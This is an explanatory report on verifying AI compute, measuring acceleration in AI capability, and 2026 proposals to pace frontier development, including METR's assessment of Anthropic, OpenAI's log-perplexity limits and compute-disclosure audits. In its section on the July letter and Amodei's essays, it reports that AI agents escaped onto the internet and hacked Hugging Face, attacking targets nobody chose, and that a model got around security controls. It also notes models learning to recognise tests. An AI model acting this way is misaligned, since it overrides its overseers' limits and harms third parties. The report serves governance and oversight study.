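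The four reports are largely compatible. With existing hardware, inspectors who had full access could confirm that chips were present and switched off. They could not yet confirm what working chips were doing without seeing secrets that companies and governments would refuse to show. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let them reopen. This seems right, so the main benefit of the research may be to make an agreement less expensive.

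The first pilot systems are small. Amodo is building one that reruns work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps to record the original computation. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more credible than a developer's own demonstration. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people doing this work as a small group of engineers. On the diplomatic side, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses past cooperation between the two countries to explore what they might agree to verify.

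### Distributed training, inference and better algorithms

Critics of compute limits argue that developers will soon be able to train large models across many small data centres, which would give inspectors far more places to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart reply that this is a reason to track chips instead of buildings, because a chip has to come from a factory wherever it ends up. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could then still be used to answer users' questions, but would not be useful in a larger training run.

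That reply works only while dangerous models need specialised chips. If ordinary consumer hardware were enough, chip tracking would lose most of its value. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could still help, since a network of that size would probably involve many people.

A limit on training does not cover inference, which is a problem because a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, or run thousands of copies at once. Inference is also hard to separate from training, because in some training the model learns from text it has just generated. One response is to count all computing done by large groups of chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, and apply different rules to different uses. Another is a separate limit on later training, which Scher and colleagues set at 10^23 FLOP. But to monitor inference, inspectors must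 know where every copy of a model is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model in a closely watched data centre that is secure enough to prevent anyone from copying it out.

The most serious objection to limits on compute is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they halved it every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, would need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, or about 4,000 H100s for the same period. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips further. Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each reduction would affect more companies and make hidden violations harder to find.

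Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed amount of compute can keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or large experiments on new algorithms, at considerable cost. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary limit but a much weaker defence of a permanent one, since every developer could comply with a cap of 10^26 while training models far more capable than its drafters had in mind.

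## Measuring AI capability against a past trend, 2024–2026

An alternative to counting compute is to measure what models can do and compare their current rate of improvement with an earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on its own capability scale. With training compute held fixed, they would still gain about 0.3 units a year, a rough estimate with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. In 2026, outside evaluators compared present and past rates at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its rate of progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic then removed most of the evaluators' best evidence from the published report.

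### Putting different tests on one scale

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

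The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which rests on one equation:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose a is 2 for both an old test and a new one, and the old test has a difficulty of 1. Model X takes only the old test and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 1. Model Y scores 88 percent on the old test, which gives it a capability of 2, and 27 percent on the new one, which puts the new test's difficulty at 2.5. Model Z takes only the new test and scores 50 percent, so its capability is 2.5. Z is 1.5 units ahead of X, and the two can be compared only because Y took both tests.

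A computer fits all these numbers together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores about 130 and GPT-5 (2025) about 150.

No single number can describe a model fully. Anthropic's models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two halves makes it count twice, although no model has changed.

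### The past slope as a baseline

The best models' scores have risen in a fairly straight line for long periods. Analysts can fit a line to one of those periods and use its slope as the baseline for later progress. The slope is a measurement, like a base-year figure, but it becomes a business-as-usual forecast when analysts use it to estimate how far models would have advanced this year.

How much faster AI capability is growing depends on where the past period ends. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, or 1.9 times as many. It also divided the same index by type of model. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then the frontier has gained 14 points a year, 2.3 times the 6 points a year that ordinary models gained.

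Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Several curves predicted the scores about equally well, so the study could not determine an exact growth rate. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and which developers can most easily train models for.

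A recent change in the rate of progress is harder to establish than an older one. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. A regulator that applied it to ten developers with steady progress would probably accuse about four of them wrongly. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate further.

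### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, carried out that kind of investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A week later it published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of its access to Anthropic. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Two Anthropic researchers often met with METR's team and helped with the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share with METR.

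The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to notes by hugobowne on an earlier Anthropic document, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its points are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI gives more weight to coding and to tasks that models carry out as agents.

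METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its more cautious overall judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This wider range seems better to use because a statistical interval usually covers only the scatter of scores around a fitted line, and METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the other evidence.

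The multiple is sensitive to the baseline years. Take an imaginary developer that followed Epoch's two slopes until October 2025 and has since gained 28 points a year:

| Past period used as the baseline | Past rate, points a year | Present rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 3.5 |
| October 2023 to October 2025 | 13.25 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | 1.9 |

According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. METR also listed possible errors in the other direction, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

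Recent unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The change is small compared with the interval, but it matters for interpreting the trend. Strong new models after Claude Mythos make it less likely that Anthropic made a single jump with that model and then returned to its old pace, which one could argue from public models alone. For example, a developer that normally gains 14 points a year and makes one extra jump of 10 will gain 24 that year, or 1.7 times its usual rate, and then go back to 14.

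Anyone who judged Anthropic only by its public models would therefore have been several months behind. A company could also slow its releases to appear to comply with a limit while continuing its research at full speed.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was also growing in the baseline years, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

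METR attributed a majority of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but gave no public percentage. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. If AI caused 60 percent of that, the rate without AI would have been about 1.36 times the old one, and if it caused 90 percent, about 1.09 times. Because these baselines are counterfactual, nobody could observe them even with complete access to Anthropic's records.

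The evidence for AI's share included staff interviews and surveys. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That figure is compatible with overall progress doubling. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55 percent of their work and no faster at the rest, the whole job would take half the time.

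But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because its staff survey was too small, with coarse questions and problematic framing. METR called the new surveys consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret. Staff told METR that AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers, and less through fully autonomous work.

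METR also looked for anything that might slow Anthropic down in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no major obstacle, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of several possible obstacles had changed as more detailed information arrived.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic and METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions, state whether Anthropic had removed anything, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles and the detailed list of the data METR had seen. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*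 that the cuts also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

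METR acknowledges that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Because readers can't examine the evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions, they have to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considers ideal. The public report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but METR couldn't describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

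METR acted as a trusted intermediary, as OPCW inspectors do at chemical plants, but the company it inspected had invited it and then decided what others could read. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models. Nothing suggests that it biased its conclusions. Still, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders cannot tell which cuts protected dangerous knowledge and which mainly protected the business. McCandlish's argument is convincing for research methods but less so for detailed growth rates, since a more exact number would teach a rival little about how to go faster.

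Congress could still check the work by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full report, a proposal thezvi supports. The report has a more immediate use in judging whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its position under that policy.

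### Other companies' figures

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reports no significant speed-up in its own progress. OpenAI reports a steep acceleration in its basic model training in 2026, but attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

All three could be right about their own companies. The companies measure progress in different ways, and each has its own supply of compute. Google and OpenAI assessed themselves, while Anthropic allowed outside review. Combining the three into an estimate for the industry would require data on common tests.

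Doubts about benchmarks apply to all such indices. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The argument doesn't refute METR, which limited its main finding to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, but it is a good reason not to assume that when an index doubles, everything a model can do has doubled too.

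### A limit of 14 points a year

Some proposals to pace AI would limit how fast capability grows. A rule could, for example, let a developer's best model gain at most 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since September 2024.

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that the best models were improving by 15.5 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 18. If a regulator obtained that result for one developer, a limit of 14 points a year would fall inside the interval. With normally distributed errors and no other evidence, there would be about an 84 percent chance that the developer had exceeded the limit. That would justify an investigation, but hardly a penalty. A regulator who wanted to keep false alarms to 1 percent could act only on estimates above 17.5, and would then miss a developer whose true rate was 17 nearly two-thirds of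 the time.

A yearly rate is more uncertain when it is measured over a shorter period. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and its o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, 120 days later. The gain of 4.4 points equals 13.4 a year, just inside the limit. But each score has a 90 percent interval of about 1.5 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the 90 percent interval for the yearly rate runs from about 7 to 20. Over a full year, the same errors would make the rate uncertain by only about 2 points either way.

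A wide interval can still prove a large violation. If a developer's past rate was exactly 14 points a year and METR's multiples applied to it, its present rate would be 26.6 points a year, with an interval from 21 to 39.

| Growth allowed | Limit, points a year | What an interval of 21 to 39 shows |
|---|---|---|
| The past rate | 14 | The developer exceeded the limit |
| Twice the past rate | 28 | Nothing definite |
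| Three times the past rate | 42 | The developer complied |

The regulator wouldn't need to know what share of the growth AI had caused, since the rule would limit all of it. But the rule would give the developer new reasons to manage its scores. A limit tied to its own past rate would reward fast growth in the baseline years, as the Kigali Amendment rewarded high HFC consumption. After that, the developer would want low scores, which it could get by leaving out the tests on which its new models had improved most. These omissions would be hard to spot in an index built mainly from the developer's private benchmarks.

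### OpenAI's proposal to limit log-perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no collection of benchmarks. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then test it on text that they have kept out of the training data:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 percent every time scores 0.69, and one that gives it 100 percent every time scores 0.

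OpenAI published approximate values for its own models. The second column below converts them into a typical probability for the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
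| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. It expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. It wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

It also proposes common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Each limit would apply to the level of capability, so regulators could compare a model with an agreed number and wouldn't need a past trend.

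Random error would be small too, because a test text can contain millions of tokens. OpenAI names comparability as the first difficulty. Developers train on different data and test on different texts, and outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because they come from its private codebase. Developers can also split text into tokens differently. Two models might give the same overall probability to a passage that one developer's software splits into 100 tokens and the other's into 125. If the first model scores 0.76 per token, the second scores 0.61 and appears to have gone far past the expected range.

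Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix that problem, but choosing the text is harder. Developers subject to a limit would want a text that their models predict badly, and a published text could end up in a developer's training data. OpenAI replies that developers can find ways to compare their models once they commit to openness. That isn't really a method, but comparison seems achievable, because an inspector could run one secret text through every company's model in a secure facility like those proposed for checking training runs.

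The lowest possible value is also unknown, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As models approach that floor, OpenAI expects smaller improvements in the value to bring larger gains in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 23 percent of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.50, but 55 percent if it is 0.65. Governments choosing between limits of 0.70 and 0.68 would have little idea how much difference the choice made.

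Gains after pretraining are harder to deal with. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. It responds only in general terms, saying that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, that later training draws out abilities the model already has, and that log-perplexity has remained useful for years. But frontier progress on Epoch AI's index sped up to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived, and a limit on log-perplexity alone would probably have missed much of that acceleration. The "other measurements" in OpenAI's proposal would therefore have to include some test of the finished model, which brings back the uncertainties of a capability index.

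## Proposals to pace AI development, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, many of the people building the most capable AI systems publicly asked for ways to slow the improvement of those systems so that safety work could keep up. They call this pacing. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed some of their own training. Researchers had also designed a way to check what share of a company's computing power goes into building better models, but nobody had settled what baseline a slowdown should be measured against.

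### What the July letter asked for

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, puts the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

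The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The companies therefore wanted the same rules for everyone and a neutral party to verify that a slowdown was happening.

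The request contained no limit or baseline. On 4 September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to keep working together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability. That would be hard to demonstrate, because analysts have several indexes of capability but no accepted index of safety.

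### Amodei's two essays

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show such faults, but that researchers could now learn a lot from existing models and an extra year or two would be worth having.

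He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a five-part federal law and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).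 The government could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

| | What companies have done | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Several publish risk reports | An assessment before training or internal use |
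| Testing | Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Mandatory outside tests, with government power to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | They have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced some | Evaluators at every frontier company |
| Speed limit | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
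| Pacing | Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks | No progress past set thresholds without better safety |

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI further delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The limits on log-perplexity that OpenAI proposed, described earlier, have not gone beyond a proposal.

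The 14-day waiting period is the closest thing in the essays to a numerical limit. It delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would let them work 1.3 times as fast, 14 days with the old model would produce about as much as 11 days with the new one, so the company would lose about 3 days. A 90-day wait would lose it about 21. If the new model would make them three times as fast, even the 14-day wait would lose the company more than 9 days. The rule's effect is therefore small while AI adds little to research, and grows as AI takes over more of it. The design seems sensible, though the choice of 14 days looks arbitrary, and Amodei calls the wait an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen.

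### A delay from a date nobody saw

Anthropic's six-week delay is the difference between the November start it originally planned and the January start it now plans. The November date is a counterfactual baseline supplied by Anthropic itself. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original schedule, so nobody else can audit the delay. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin.

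There is some independent reason to believe a delay occurred. Anthropic had told investors in a share prospectus on 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining a model by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But the prospectus statement does not show how much the delay will slow Anthropic's progress.

Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better algorithms while training is delayed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls these unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could produce a sudden jump when training resumes. If a company's methods improve by 5 percent a month during a two-month delay, it will get about 10 percent more from the same chips when it starts than it would have at the original date, which makes up for part of the delay. Anthropic's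 transfer of staff to safety work should reduce this effect, but outsiders have no figures for how much.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants evaluators inside each company to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. They would report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman promised in September that OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

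An evaluator with good access could settle some of the doubts about Anthropic's delay by looking at its earlier plans and the date training begins. The 14-day wait is harder to check because it doesn't apply to safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An evaluator would need to see what staff were using the new model for, not just which team they belonged to.

Evaluators' access has already fallen short of the original promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect intellectual property. METR had the same problem when it assessed Anthropic's acceleration.

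The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The Accenture contract is more worrying, because Anthropic is choosing its own auditor, as carbon-credit developers do. Bank supervisors work for a regulator, so a bank can't replace them with more agreeable ones. A law could protect AI evaluators in the same way by having the government choose them and charge the companies a fee.

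### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosure

Lifland argues that almost every pacing plan needs a verified account of how a company uses its computing power, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody is watching. This applies even to a waiting period, where inspectors have to know that no research job is running the new model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out how to produce such an account. Both write for the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works. Their method has four steps:

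1. **Log every workload.** The company records each job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, on what type of chip and with what data. If an AI agent started the job, the record identifies the agent. For customers' requests, the company also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to store it.
2. **Classify the workloads.** The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. People and AI models then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
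3. **Publish the shares.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the percentages, its methods and the estimated error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities research.
4. **Audit the result.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen give two examples of what a company might publish, in which the share of computing used to improve capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent.

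| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into later training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips running and sells most of the freed capacity to customers, so pacing might cost it less than a shutdown would, at least until a rival releases a better model.

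### Sixty-six percent of what?

The company could cut the share of its computing power used for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent without reducing the amount, because its total computing power is likely to grow. Suppose it starts with 100 units and uses 66 of them for capabilities. If it has 330 units a few years later, a 20 percent cap still allows it to use 66.

The cap may still have slowed it down. If it would otherwise have kept spending 66 percent, it would now be using 218 units, so it is 152 below the counterfactual. As with Country A and Country B at the start, the verdict depends on the baseline:

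| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| With the cap of 20% | Complies exactly |
| With its own past use of 66 units | No change |
| With 66% of the new total | 152 units lower |

A government that mainly wanted to stop research from speeding up might prefer a cap in chip-hours, which would not rise when a company bought more chips. But better algorithms would still let the company do more with each hour. A cap on the share of computing used for research would apply equally to companies of different sizes, and a company couldn't loosen it by using more computing power in a baseline year. But it would affect companies very differently. One that already used most of its computing to serve customers might have to change almost nothing, much as Kyoto's caps required little of countries whose industries had closed.

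In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI can improve itself) by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. No audit could confirm the length of the delay, because the estimate compares futures with and without the cap, and only one of them can happen. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

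### How accurate the disclosures could be

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their design isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under competitive pressure could game it. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. That estimate is their own and should be tested inside a real company before any law relies on it.

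If the 6 percent refers to the company's total computing, it is small enough that an auditor could be confident a fall from 66 to 20 percent was real. Checking a 15 percent cap would be harder, because a company that reported 15 might be using 21. At a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, or 19 times the European Union's threshold. Disclosures of this accuracy could show where most of a company's effort was going but could not rule out a large secret training run.

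Classification may cause more trouble than counting. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research sharply, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. The random sample should help catch mislabelled projects. If 10 percent of the computing labelled as other research was really capabilities research, and the auditor chose 30 projects with odds in proportion to their size, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share was 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. But the auditor would still have to recognise the project, probably from documents written by the company's own researchers.

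Dean and Larsen want companies to begin by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks they already file under California law. Later, they want the figures moved into financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. This seems one of the most practical parts of the plan, because it gives people inside the company a personal reason to care whether the figures are right, and executives might check them more carefully themselves.

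### Acting only after a threshold

Dean and Larsen's cap would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong. In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a conditional plan, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that experts first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making automated research safer or helping society withstand attacks.

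This plan does little harm if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. Fist and colleagues give weight to that possibility because more advanced AI could bring new medicines and faster economic growth. They also note that a "paced" company might still improve its models much faster than companies do today, because they measure the slowdown against what fully automated research would achieve without restraint. They imagine a world in which, without pacing, an advance as large as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could happen every day.

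It is hard to know when a company has crossed the threshold. When Fist and colleagues wrote their report, Anthropic's own tests showed that its Mythos models had begun a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. A threshold based on Anthropic's tests might have applied immediately, but one based on Epoch AI's index would not have. METR's later assessment of Anthropic showed that an agency relying on public results could also act months late.

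The two plans can work together, although they reflect different attitudes to risk. A government with a conditional plan still has to check that a company moves its resources after crossing the threshold, and it would need something like Dean and Larsen's disclosures to do so. If companies started publishing these disclosures now, the government would also have a record of what each company did before crossing the threshold.

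### The United States and China

Governments have agreed on much less than companies have proposed. In September, during a Chinese state visit hosted by President Trump, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei mentions in his second essay. A hotline could help prevent either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require anyone to accept limits or inspections.

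Fist and colleagues recommended that the American and Chinese governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability, and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Shih and colleagues add that a broad goal must first become a concrete claim that somebody can check. For example, "We develop AI responsibly" could become "no new model helped with research for 14 days after training".

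They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An embedded evaluator would be an example of oversight. Sealed commitments, which let a company show later that it has not altered a record, are closer to proof, and secure chips or network taps would be infrastructure. Oversight could start soonest, because it needs people more than new equipment, but it might also be the hardest for two rival governments to accept.

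Amodei himself considers a global agreement on the pace of AI unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft. These measures might give the United States more room to slow down, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a joint limit would keep it in second place.

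### The case against limits

The American Conservative argues that pacing would protect the leading companies from competition and create an AI cartel. New rules would cost every company money, which Anthropic and OpenAI could afford but a new company might not. The magazine also suspects that pacing would hurt openly available models, which anyone can download and run.

The comparison with a cartel is partly fair, since OPEC+ also consists of producers who agree to limit their output. Legislators could exempt companies below a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most newcomers. But a newcomer that grew large enough to challenge the leaders would become subject to the limit just as it was catching up.

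David Sacks, a technology investor, objects to the bureaucracy and says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and register cars, which are notorious for long queues. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Both could be right, because drivers tolerate the queues, but a delay of a few months matters more to an AI company than to a driver renewing a licence.

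Slower AI progress could also delay treatments that save lives. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay could mean many more deaths. He argues that an accident or a misused model could kill even more people, and that a serious disaster would also delay the benefits. Whether he is right depends on how likely such a disaster is, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

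Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

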